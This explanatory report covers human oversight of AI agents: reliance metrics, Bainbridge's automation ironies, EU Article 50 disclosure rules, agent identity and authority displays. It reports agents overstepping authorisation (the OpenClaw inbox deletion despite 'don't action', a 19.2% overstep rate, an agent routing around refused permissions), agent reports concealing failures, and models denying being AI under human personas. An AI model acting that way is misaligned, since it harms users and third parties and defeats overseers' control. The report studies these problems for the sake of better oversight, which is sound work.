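# Human-AI configuration in agent systems: showing identity and authority, discouraging overreliance, and testing with real users

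## What human-AI configuration means when an AI can act

Human-AI configuration is how a person and an AI system divide work: which one decides, which one carries out the decision, and how much of the system's part the person can see. For example, a translator might correct a machine's draft, or a manager might let software answer customers overnight. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the phrase in this neutral sense in its general AI risk framework of January 2023, for arrangements ranging from fully manual to fully autonomous.

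The phrase is also the name of the seventh of twelve risks listed in the generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide for organisations. The risk covers arrangements and interactions that can lead to five outcomes. A person may inappropriately anthropomorphize the system, crediting it with human traits it lacks. They may also show algorithmic aversion, rejecting the system's help without good reason, or automation bias, which NIST describes as "excessive deference to automated systems". The other two outcomes are over-reliance and emotional entanglement.

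The five problems overlap. In its longer discussion, NIST treats over-reliance as a case of automation bias and expects it to grow as systems become more complex and more reliable. Aversion is the opposite problem: experts who know little about how these systems work may avoid them, depriving themselves and others of the benefit. Designing against one can therefore cause the other. For example, a warning that frightened people into refusing everything would end over-reliance but make the system useless.

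### From wrong content to wrong deeds

NIST wrote the definition for generative AI in general, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video. In its account, a false output mostly causes harm when someone believes it. For example, a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis after believing a model's false summary of a patient's records, though the doctor might have noticed the error.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as email, files, a browser or a payment service, to reach a goal someone gave it. With an agent, there may be no one in the doctor's role, so an error can take effect before anyone has read it. In their position paper on human oversight, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list silent deletion of files, unauthorised financial transactions and exposure of private data among the possible harms. They add that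 reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch such errors, and that testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible system might take.

Suppose a small company has an office agent with access to email, files and a payment account. The office manager is its user, the person who instructs it and on whose behalf it acts. The manager asks it to pay this week's invoices and let the suppliers know. One supplier has sent the same €4,800 invoice twice, the second time as a reminder. A chatbot that mistook the reminder for a new invoice would list the payment twice, and the manager would have a decent chance of noticing while entering the payments. An agent that made the same mistake would pay the supplier €9,600. It might also email the supplier to confirm both payments. The supplier is a third party, someone who deals with the agent without having instructed it.

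### One pass through the loop

Agents of this kind run in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the one used by the company's coding agent. At each step, the model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the surrounding program executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for the company's agent software. Following the office example through one pass of the loop shows where a person can still learn something or step in.

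The instruction is the first such place, and the one that takes the least effort to use. The manager can add "ask me before anything over €1,000", but this is only a request, and the model may misread it or lose track of it. A limit in the payment software holds however the model interprets the request. That limit is part of the agent's authority, which is the set of actions the surrounding system allows.

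Next the model works out a plan, which some agents display. A displayed plan can show the manager that the agent has counted seven invoices when there should be six, and the manager can correct it by typing one line. But the model chooses each later step based on the results of earlier ones, so its actions can differ from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what the agent will do.

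The model then makes a tool call, the step on which most safeguards depend. The call is only text that names a tool and gives the details to pass to it, in this case a transfer, an amount and an account number. No money moves until the surrounding program executes the request. Before that happens, developers can have their own code intercept, change or block the call, according to Anthropic's documentation. An approval prompt, the dialogue that pauses an agent until a person allows or refuses one action, also belongs between request and execution. This is the last point at which a refusal can prevent a mistake entirely. After a consequential action, one that is hard to undo or harmful if wrong, people can only try to repair the damage.

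The bank's result goes into the prompt for the next query. A manager who is watching learns that the first €4,800 has left the account and can stop the agent before the second transfer. Few people watch that closely. According to Anthropic, a quick question takes the agent two or three turns, while a complex task can chain dozens of tool calls. The supplier sees only the agent's email.

Finally, the model stops requesting tools and writes a report stating that seven invoices were paid and the suppliers informed. A manager who was at lunch first learns what happened from this report, which is the agent's own account. Mitchell and colleagues point to research on agents whose reports concealed failures. A record of the tool calls and their results is better evidence than the report, but someone has to read it.

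### Two ways of being wrong about an AI

At each of these points the person either lets the agent's work stand or does not, and the work is either right or wrong. That gives four possible outcomes, two of them mistakes. Overreliance is accepting the AI's output or action when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. As rates:

- overreliance = P(accept | AI wrong)
- underreliance = P(reject | AI right)

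The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate has its own denominator. For overreliance, the denominator is the number of errors the AI made, however few.

Suppose the office agent proposes 100 actions to the manager, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

| | Manager accepts | Manager rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Agent is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

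The manager let through 8 of the agent's 10 errors, an overreliance rate of 80%, and rejected the agent's work in 2 of the 90 cases where it was right, an underreliance rate of about 2%. The manager still made the correct decision in 90 of 100 cases (88 + 2), and that 90% accuracy looks like competent supervision even though most of the errors were missed.

A manager who approved all 100 without reading a word would also score 90%. So would a much more careful one who caught 8 of the 10 errors at the price of refusing 8 good actions (82 + 8 = 90). Overall accuracy cannot tell these three people apart, and the reason is visible once it is written out. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then

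accuracy = p × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − overreliance).

Overreliance has a weight of 1 − p in the accuracy figure, which here is one tenth. If the agent is right 99% of the time, catching every error instead of none raises accuracy by only one percentage point. Accuracy therefore becomes a weaker measure of how well a person checks the agent as the agent improves.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If a needless refusal wastes a minute and a wrong action takes an hour to fix, the manager in the table loses eight hours and two minutes and the careful one loses two hours and eight minutes, even though their accuracy is identical.

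*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. With the plainest display, participants accepted 56.2% of the wrong advice (overreliance) and rejected 32.2% of the right advice (underreliance), and 61.8% of their decisions were correct. A fuller display added the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. With that display, correct decisions rose to 66.9% and underreliance fell to 22.6%, but overreliance rose to 64.6%.

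That last rise could be noise, since the four versions of the display did not differ detectably in how often people caught errors (p = .218). The evidence is firmer when the groups are pooled: participants who saw the separate assessments overrode 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who did not (p = .040). Either way, accuracy rose because people agreed more, and the study found no improvement in telling good advice from bad. Someone who accepted everything would have scored 75%, better than the average in any of the four groups, so accuracy alone would favor a supervisor who never checks the AI's advice. The participants were weighing advice and no money changed hands, so these rates are weak evidence of how people would supervise office agents, but a supervisor who accepts everything would still be as accurate as the agent.

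Researchers compute these rates in different ways. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the common practice, also followed here, of measuring reliance separately on good and bad outputs. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported accuracy, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Their own formula for over-reliance takes the number of correct first decisions that people changed to incorrect ones on the AI's advice and divides it by the number of cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed. This has the advantage of leaving out people who accept a wrong answer they would have given anyway. But it requires a first decision from the person, which 20 of the 22 studies collected. The office manager does not decide on each payment before the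 agent proposes it, because the agent was meant to save that work. For agents, usually only the simpler rates are available, and they should not be compared with percentages from Raees and Papangelis's formula.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) offers one explanation for why a competent manager would let eight errors in ten through. In chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, designers had automated whatever they could and left human operators with two jobs, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Automation had removed the practice that both jobs require.

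Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. They also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a sense of this. Operators of automated systems are asked to take over when something unusual has happened, so they should be more skilled than average at that point.

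Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People can likewise click to approve an agent's action without noticing what it is. Operators are also asked to judge whether the machine is doing the job properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than they do.

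Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies to office work. A reactor fault can need an immediate response, but a payment request can sit in a queue until Monday, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. The office manager also has no manual dexterity to lose. The problem of missing context still applies, though. A manager who processed the invoices personally would remember paying that supplier on Tuesday, but one who only approves them would not, even without any loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument directly to AI agents, and describe the evidence in that setting as still emerging.

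Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. As p rises in the formula above, the supervisor sees fewer errors to practise on, and it becomes harder to tell from the accuracy figure that the supervisor has stopped catching them.

### Present and effective

A safeguard is present if it exists and runs as designed. For example, an approval prompt appears before every payment, shows the right amount, and stops the transfer when someone presses "refuse". A safeguard is effective if people do better because of it, meaning that fewer wrong actions get through and not too many right ones are stopped. Effectiveness depends on both the software and how people use it on ordinary working days. The manager in the table had a prompt that worked perfectly 100 times, but that doesn't show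 it was effective.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes lapses in which users stay involved in an agent's work but accept its output without properly evaluating it. In a first study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, users were often unaware of these lapses. The study is too small to show how common this is, but if the finding holds up, asking users whether they check the agent's work will not reveal whether they do.

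NIST's 2023 framework suggests collecting data on how often, and why, people overrule AI systems in use, and its 2024 volume recommends involving end users in testing. The office agent's log would show 96 approvals and 4 refusals, but not which of the approvals were mistakes. Somebody would have to establish which actions were wrong, independently of the manager and the agent, before anyone could calculate how often the manager approved wrong actions or refused correct ones.

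## How an agent shows that it is an AI and whom it acts for

The supplier in the office example sees only the agent's email, which confirms the double payment of €4,800. If the office manager appears to have written it, the supplier's bookkeeper may well accept it, since a manager presumably knows what the office has paid. The bookkeeper might recheck the ledger if they knew that software had written the email.

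Identity disclosure means telling a person that they are dealing with an AI and whom it acts for. It can answer three questions. The first is whether the sender is an AI, which affects how much checking the message needs. The second is which agent it is, meaning the product and ideally the particular installation, so that someone can trace a fault or block a misbehaving program. The third is whom it acts for, meaning the person or company responsible for the message, which the bookkeeper needs to know in order to return €4,800. Messages often include only one of these answers. A footer reading "written with AI" doesn't tell the bookkeeper whom to call, and an accounts department's signature doesn't show whether anyone there has read the email.

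The user and third parties also start out knowing different things. The manager set the agent up and knows that it is software, but may still lose track of whether a colleague or the agent wrote a message in a long thread. The supplier starts with no information. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), a study of privacy when agents send messages automatically, adds another party, the subject, whose information the message contains. A subject may never see the message, so a label inside it would not reach them.

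### One email, followed to the ledger

The office agent sends email by calling a tool, and its developers choose which mailbox that tool uses. If it uses the manager's mailbox, the supplier sees the manager's name in the sender line, which correctly identifies the company but wrongly suggests that a person wrote the message. A separate address, such as one beginning "invoice-agent", avoids this. It also stays visible in more places than a label in the text, because mail programs usually show the sender in the inbox, in notifications and above quoted replies.

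A reader on a phone may have to scroll to see a label at the bottom of the email. The bookkeeper will probably see a label at the top, but a colleague who receives only the forwarded payment details will not. Once someone has typed the two payments into the ledger, there is no record there of where they came from.

| Question | Where the email can answer it | How the answer disappears |
|---|---|---|
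| Is this an AI? | Sender address; label at the top of the text | The agent uses the manager's mailbox; someone forwards the text without the label |
| Which agent is it? | Product name and reference number in the signature or the technical header | Mail programs hide headers; replies cut off signatures |
| For whom does it act? | Company domain; a line reading "on behalf of" | An outside service sends the email from its own domain |

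Information about whom an agent acts for can also be lost when it hands work to a second agent. Suppose the office agent passes the job of notifying suppliers to a mailing agent run by another company. If the mailing agent receives a recipient, an amount and an instruction, but not the name of the office manager's company, it cannot include that name in its message. It might instead name the mailing service, or the office agent because that agent sent the instruction. Either name would correctly identify a participant, but the supplier still would not know whom to ask for the correct account to refund.

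Developers can prevent this by making the company's name and the first agent's identity required fields in the handover, and by having the mail tool insert them into every message. Instructing the model to introduce itself is weaker, just as "ask me before anything over €1,000" is weaker than a limit in the payment software. The reply address also matters, because if the bookkeeper's question about the double payment goes back to the agent that made the mistake, the bookkeeper knows the company's name but still hasn't reached a person.

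### Article 50 and the Commission's guidelines

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the organisations that develop AI systems and market or use them under their own name, to design any system that deals directly with people so that they know it is an AI. On its face, the article covers only whether the system is an AI.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) calls on providers to build agents that disclose both that they are AI and which person they act for, because people need to see where an agent's authority comes from and who answers for the consequences. Sometimes a provider cannot know whom an agent will contact, such as which suppliers an office agent will write to. In such cases, the Commission wants providers to design and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely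 to encounter a person.

The disclosure duty does not cover calls between agents whose output is not meant to reach a person. The office agent's handover to the mailing agent therefore needs no notice, but the resulting email does. Agents should also identify themselves to the person instructing them at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation. These steps include any point where an agent relies on another AI system's output. For instance, a manager approving a payment should be able to see that another agent supplied the bank details.

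Providers may choose the format, and the European Commission gives an AI label at the top of an agent's email as one example. It also lists notices that are not enough on their own:

- a disclosure that appears only in terms and conditions, web addresses or documentation
- a mark that only software can read
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a human-like representation that may mislead
- a general statement that a website uses AI
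- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"

The notice must come no later than the first interaction with each person. One prominent notice will usually do, but riskier settings are likely to need reminders. Under the guidelines, these include any situation in which people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. Providers should also avoid habituation, in which people pay less attention to a repeated signal and which the guidelines call "banner blindness". Reminders can themselves cause habituation, and the guidelines leave their frequency to the provider's judgement.

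The duty has two limits that matter for office agents. One is that AI-written messages need no disclosure if people have properly reviewed them and sent them as the main correspondents. The mere possibility of review does not count. This limit is hard to apply because a log records the same approval whether a manager read the email closely or never opened it. A provider relying on this exclusion would need better evidence of review than a logged approval.

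The other limit is an exception for cases where it is obvious that the system is an AI. The European Commission restricts it to situations with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the system's expected audience. General awareness that chatbots and agents exist is not enough. Code assistants available only to professional developers and internal assistants for trained employees qualify, but help-desk chatbots whose answers people may mistake for a human's do not. The exception might therefore cover a trained office manager but not the supplier who reads the agent's email.

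The guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026 under the number C(2026) 5054. Formal adoption was to follow once all language versions existed, and the guidelines were to apply only from then. The Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted. It lists versions in 23 languages and a last update of 5 November 2026, but no separate number or date for the formal adoption.

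The article itself is binding, so a provider whose agent passes for human risks a fine under the Act. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. For systems that interact with people, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* confirms that providers can choose adequate measures themselves while taking the guidelines into account. A provider whose agent discloses that it is an AI but never names its principal departs from the guidelines, and a court would have to decide whether that also breaches the article.

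### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

Before the article applied, most agent makers documented no such notice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, catalogued 30 widely used agents: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. It found no documented default disclosure to users or third parties for 21 of them.

The AI Agent Index says that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature", which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Its *Further Details* explains that the researchers used only public information and ran no experimental tests, although they explored interfaces and demos where they could. Some of the 21 agents with no documented disclosure may have identified themselves as AI anyway, and a documented notice may not appear in practice. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries,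 but only 4 of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The figure is best read as a measure of what companies documented.

It also describes products as of 31 December 2025, seven months before Article 50 applied, so it cannot show how many comply with the law now. It does show where compliance was likely to be awkward. Staufer and colleagues found that the business platforms generally left it to their customers to tell people about the AI, but Article 50(1) puts that duty on the provider. A customer may itself become a provider if it develops a system in-house, or if it modifies an existing one and uses it under its own name. A small company that only switches on a ready-made office agent is in a different position. It needs to know, before the first email goes out, whether the product adds a notice or leaves that to the company.

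### Identity that software can read

Websites can check a browsing agent's identity in ways that people cannot. The simplest is to read the user-agent string, a line of text that browsers and other programs send with each request to identify themselves. A program can send a false string, so some agent makers also publish the ranges of internet addresses their agents use. A website can then check whether a request bearing the agent's name came from one of those addresses.

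A signed request gives stronger evidence than a user-agent string, which an impersonator can copy. The agent's operator holds a private cryptographic key and publishes a matching public one. The operator's software signs chosen parts of each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key made the request and that nobody has since altered the signed parts.

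Staufer and colleagues found stable user-agent strings and address ranges for only 7 of the 30 agents. Six used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser, along with home or local internet addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Developers have a practical reason to make agents blend in, since websites may block traffic that they recognise as automated. The maker of the tool Browser Use advertised browsing "like a human", and Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity says its assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user, although a business can ask a human assistant who calls to identify themselves.

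A valid signature on a request mainly identifies the agent. It shows a website that the request comes from ChatGPT Agent, but not which customer sent the agent or whether that customer authorised the purchase. Digital credentials could provide some of this missing information. The European Commission points to EU Digital Identity Wallets and the proposed European Business Wallets, which can store electronic attestations of an agent's identity, attributes and authorisations. A supplier's ordering system could then check that the office agent acts for a particular company, though it would need to check separately what the agent is allowed to do.

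People don't automatically see any of this. A server verifies the signature, may record the result, and passes the order to a clerk, whose screen shows an ordinary order. The clerk learns the result only if the website's developers display it in words on that screen and the clerk notices them. This is why a machine-readable mark alone does not satisfy the Commission. Signed email can also leave the reader unaware that an agent wrote it. Mail servers' cryptographic signatures show which domain sent a message, but the manager and the agent may both write from the company's domain, and the signature is equally valid for either.

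### An experiment with 1,500 adults

There is good evidence that people can notice and remember a label on the screen, at least when it is prominent, but much weaker evidence that the label changes what they do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both effects with 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 applied.

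Participants first rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. They then chatted for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated their support again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. The researchers varied only the disclosure. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. The last group saw the same label and banner, but its card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its purpose.

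| Disclosure | Participants | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The label made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, a threshold they had set in advance. The label also left people's warmth towards the chatbot and their sense of being manipulated practically unchanged. But disclosing the instructions cut the shift roughly in half.

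Inattention does not explain the label's failure, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. Memory is a poor measure on its own, however, because 29.5% of the people who had seen no label also "remembered" one. A common correction for guessing assumes that people who missed the label would claim to have seen it at the same rate as people who never had one:

genuine recall = (97.8 − 29.5) / (100 − 29.5) ≈ 97%.

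The correction changes almost nothing here because the label was hard to miss. It could matter much more for a small footer. If 60% of readers reported seeing the footer and the false-memory rate were the same, genuine recall would be only about 43%. Without an unlabelled group, researchers could not separate genuine recall from false memory.

The likelier explanation is that participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of every group, including the unlabelled one, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The supplier, by contrast, has few clues that an agent wrote an email sent in the manager's name, and so might learn something from a label. The experiment therefore doesn't show that labelling such emails is pointless, though the effect may still be modest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which conversations were about equally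 persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

The experiment also bears on the question "For whom does it act?" The researchers told everyone that the chat was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so all three groups knew in general terms whose side the chatbot was on. The first two groups still moved by about 13 points. The third, which also learned what the campaign had told the chatbot to do, moved less. The design cannot separate the effect of the stated goal from that of the method or the order to conceal it, and an order to conceal would make most people wary. Still, when an agent negotiates or sells, naming its principal may not protect people enough. The purpose of a payment notice is clear enough, and the supplier probably needs the company's name most.

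### What disclosure costs an honest sender

The study did not measure whether participants whose opinions shifted less ended up with more accurate beliefs, so a smaller shift was not necessarily an improvement. The chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and some participants may have discounted good arguments because of their source. A disclosure could therefore reduce overreliance and increase underreliance in the same person.

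Research on written messages suggests that this worry is justified. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which recipients placed less trust in text they believed an AI had written. Disclosed AI use also lowered trust in the sender, because recipients took it as a sign of low effort and insincerity. The paper connects this to a broader finding that people value work partly by the effort they think went into it. Recipients could therefore value an accurate email less if the office agent wrote it in two seconds than if a manager spent ten minutes writing the same email.

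*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes more precisely what the recipient discounts. Participants read hypothetical messages in which someone apologised or blamed another person, with or without a label saying that the sender had used AI. They then estimated how likely each message was to come from a warm person and from a cold one. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much each message revealed about the sender's character. Messages labelled as AI-assisted revealed less. An apology usually works partly because it is hard for the sender to make, and readers may suspect that an AI-assisted one was not.

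That penalty should matter less for a payment confirmation, where readers don't expect warmth. According to *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, users of AI writing tools find them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships. But an office agent will also write to suppliers about late payments or complaints, where the relationship matters, and companies will be tempted to leave the label off those messages. Writers may not feel that they are hiding anything, because people tend to declare themselves the authors of AI-generated text even when they feel little ownership of it, according to evidence cited in the same paper.

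A company could try to reduce the penalty by adding that an employee had checked the figures. This is useful if it is true. If the employee merely clicked "approve", the supplier would have been better off with the plain AI label, which gives no false assurance.

The timing of disclosure also seems to matter. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants dealt with an AI agent that had a hidden incentive. Those who received disclosures of its manipulation shifted their beliefs less than the control group did. Everyone learned the agent's true incentive at the end, but the disclosure group still rated its advice lower than the control group did, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the question. This supports the rule that disclosure should come at first contact, though the agent in this study deserved the distrust, and disclosure could have a different effect when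 the agent is honest.

Trust in AI in general fell in both groups. A supplier who has recently dealt with a manipulative agent could therefore ignore an accurate email from an honest office agent. The experiments show that disclosure can lower trust, but not that it makes trust more accurate. To test whether a label helps, researchers would have to show people correct and incorrect messages, with and without the label, and see whether it reduces acceptance of the incorrect messages more than of the correct ones.

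### Names, faces and voices

The name, picture or voice chosen for an agent can undercut the notice that it is an AI. If a supplier gets an email from "Anna, Accounts" with an AI label beneath the greeting, the supplier reads a human name before the label that contradicts it. A photograph of a smiling employee beside a chat window also suggests that a person is replying. The European Commission treats a human profile picture and a natural-sounding voice as making it less obvious that a system is an AI, and so as reasons why a provider may not be able to skip the notice.

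Voice probably has the strongest effect on whether people treat an agent as a person. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which even crude synthetic voices led people to be polite to computers and attribute personalities to them. Listeners also applied gender stereotypes to machines with male or female voices. Speech gives a stronger impression of personhood than text, even when people know that the speaker is artificial. People can therefore know that they are talking to an AI and still treat it as a person, including trusting it as they would a confident colleague. NIST lists this anthropomorphizing as a risk, and a label that only tells people they are dealing with an AI may do little to reduce it.

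The evidence here does not yet prove that a face or voice outweighs a label, because it comes from separate studies. Proof would take an experiment that varied both and compared the results. In the chatbot experiment, the label did not make people feel any cooler towards the chatbot, which is consistent with the idea, but nearly all of them knew what they were talking to anyway.

A business that gives its agent a human persona to seem friendly may also make it less likely to admit that it is an AI. Gausen and colleagues tested whether AI models disclose this when asked directly, using 7,000 text interactions and 42,000 voice test cases. With an ordinary instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", disclosure rates were often high. They dropped substantially when the instructions gave the model a human role, such as a woman called Jane, and could fall almost to zero when the instructions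 forbade the model to admit to being an AI. Rates also varied between companies and between text and voice.

Gausen and colleagues propose that developers build honest answers about being an AI into the model itself, so that it still gives them when another company embeds it in a phone line or messaging service and leaves out the on-screen label. Under their rule, an agent playing a maths tutor may agree that it is a maths tutor but must not agree that it is human. The European Commission also expects a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is. On a phone call, asking may be a person's only way to find out.

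Disclosure on request works only if the person thinks to ask. A bookkeeper who receives a friendly email from Anna about two payments has no particular reason to wonder whether Anna is a person. If the sender name were "Invoice agent for" followed by the company's name, the bookkeeper would know that the sender is software and whom to contact. The sender name is also the one line that usually stays visible in the inbox.

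## How an interface shows and sets what the agent may do

A supplier can see from the sender name whose agent wrote an email, but not how much that agent may pay, to whom or until when. The office manager who set the agent up may not know either. The question "What may the agent do?" can have four different answers at the same time.

| Meaning | The office agent |
|---|---|
| Capability: what it could technically do with its tools and accounts | Pay anyone, up to the balance of the company's bank account |
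| Authority: what the system around it permits | Pay suppliers on the company's list, up to €5,000 per payment |
| Belief: what the user thinks it may do | Pay listed suppliers, up to €5,000 per week |
| Intention: what the user wanted | Pay each of this week's six invoices once |

Limits keep an agent's authority smaller than its capability only if they cover every route to the same action. If the agent also has a browser with access to the company's online banking, it can pay through the bank's website, where the payment software's €5,000 limit doesn't apply. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee described a similar problem with a coding agent, which stopped asking for permission after several refusals but carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new route respected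 those refusals. Agents normally look for another way after a refusal, which is useful if the person meant "not with that file" but alarming if they meant "not at all". A plain "deny" button doesn't distinguish between the two.

An agent's authority can also be wider than its task. Both payments of €4,800 are under the limit and go to a listed supplier, so the software permits a double payment that the manager never wanted. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace in order to change one project, and it changed other projects as well without breaking any rule. A rule allowing one payment per invoice number would help the manager, but a lower limit would do little because a duplicate invoice is for the same amount as the original.

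A manager's beliefs about what the agent may do affect how closely they watch it. A manager who thinks €5,000 is the weekly total has no reason to look for the second payment, because they expect the software to stop it. People may not notice that they have misunderstood. In the survey, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described partial understanding or none.

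### An inbox deleted in February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost more than 200 emails because of such gaps. Yue had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a person's email and calendar. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), it performed well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then connected it to a larger, real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. Yue ran to the computer to halt it. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026).

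*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the failure to compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long task exceeds that limit, the agent's software replaces older parts with a summary. The summary apparently left out the instruction to wait. The small test inbox could not have revealed the problem if it never produced enough text to trigger compaction, so weeks of good behaviour there gave Yue a false belief about what the agent would do.

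OpenClaw was able to delete email, and its connection to the mailbox allowed it to. Yue's instruction said what she wanted but did not change the agent's authority. With a read-only connection, any request to delete would have failed, regardless of what the model had lost from its context. Afterwards the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. But compaction could remove that promise too, because it was text in the same kind of record as the instruction.

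### Overstepping in one run out of five

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents do more than the user asked. They collected 44 documented cases and built 286 test tasks from them. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent programs, which made 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of runs, the agent took an action that the researchers had marked in advance as outside the user's instruction. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and program.

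The researchers deliberately left these actions technically possible and made sure that an agent could finish every task without them. The 19.2% is therefore how often agents overstep when only an instruction limits them. The office manager's €1,000 request is such an instruction.

The evidence from Zhang and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks around pressures that had caused agents to go wrong before. Ordinary work, such as processing invoices, probably contains fewer of these pressures, so the rate there may be lower. It could also be higher, because they counted only the oversteps they had specified in advance and may have missed others.

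In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than with planted malicious instructions (17.6%, p = .002). More reasoning effort made no overall difference to how often they overstepped. Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so a manager who sees that an agent has paid the invoices can't infer that it stayed within its instructions.

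Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The researchers did not assign consultation at random, so agents may have consulted more often in tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went beyond the instruction, whereas real users approve many such proposals.

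### What an authority display should state

An authority display is the part of the interface that shows a person what the agent may do. For the office agent, it could fit on one screen.

| What to state | Example for the office agent | Misunderstanding it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Invoices folder, accounts mailbox, one payment account | That the agent sees only the invoices and not the rest of the mailbox |
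| Actions | Can read and send email; cannot delete it | That "access to email" means reading only |
| Spending or time limits | €5,000 per payment, €12,000 per week, 30 minutes per run | That the limit for one payment covers the whole week |
| Duration | Access ends on Friday at 18:00 | That last month's permission has lapsed |
| Reversibility | Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days; the agent cannot recall a payment | That the manager can undo any mistake |
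| Stopping and withdrawing | "Stop now", on phone and computer; "Remove bank access" | That closing the window stops the agent |

Stopping an agent and withdrawing its permission need separate controls. A stop button ends the current run, but the agent may still have access to the bank account when the next run starts. Removing access prevents later payments, but the agent may look for another way to finish the task. Yue needed a stop control that worked from a phone. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports repeated failed attempts to stop the agent remotely.

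Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether an action can be rolled back and how. They found that practitioners already consider reversibility when deciding whether to approve a request. This information is easy to leave out because it depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Deleting a file, for example, is much less serious if a backup exists.

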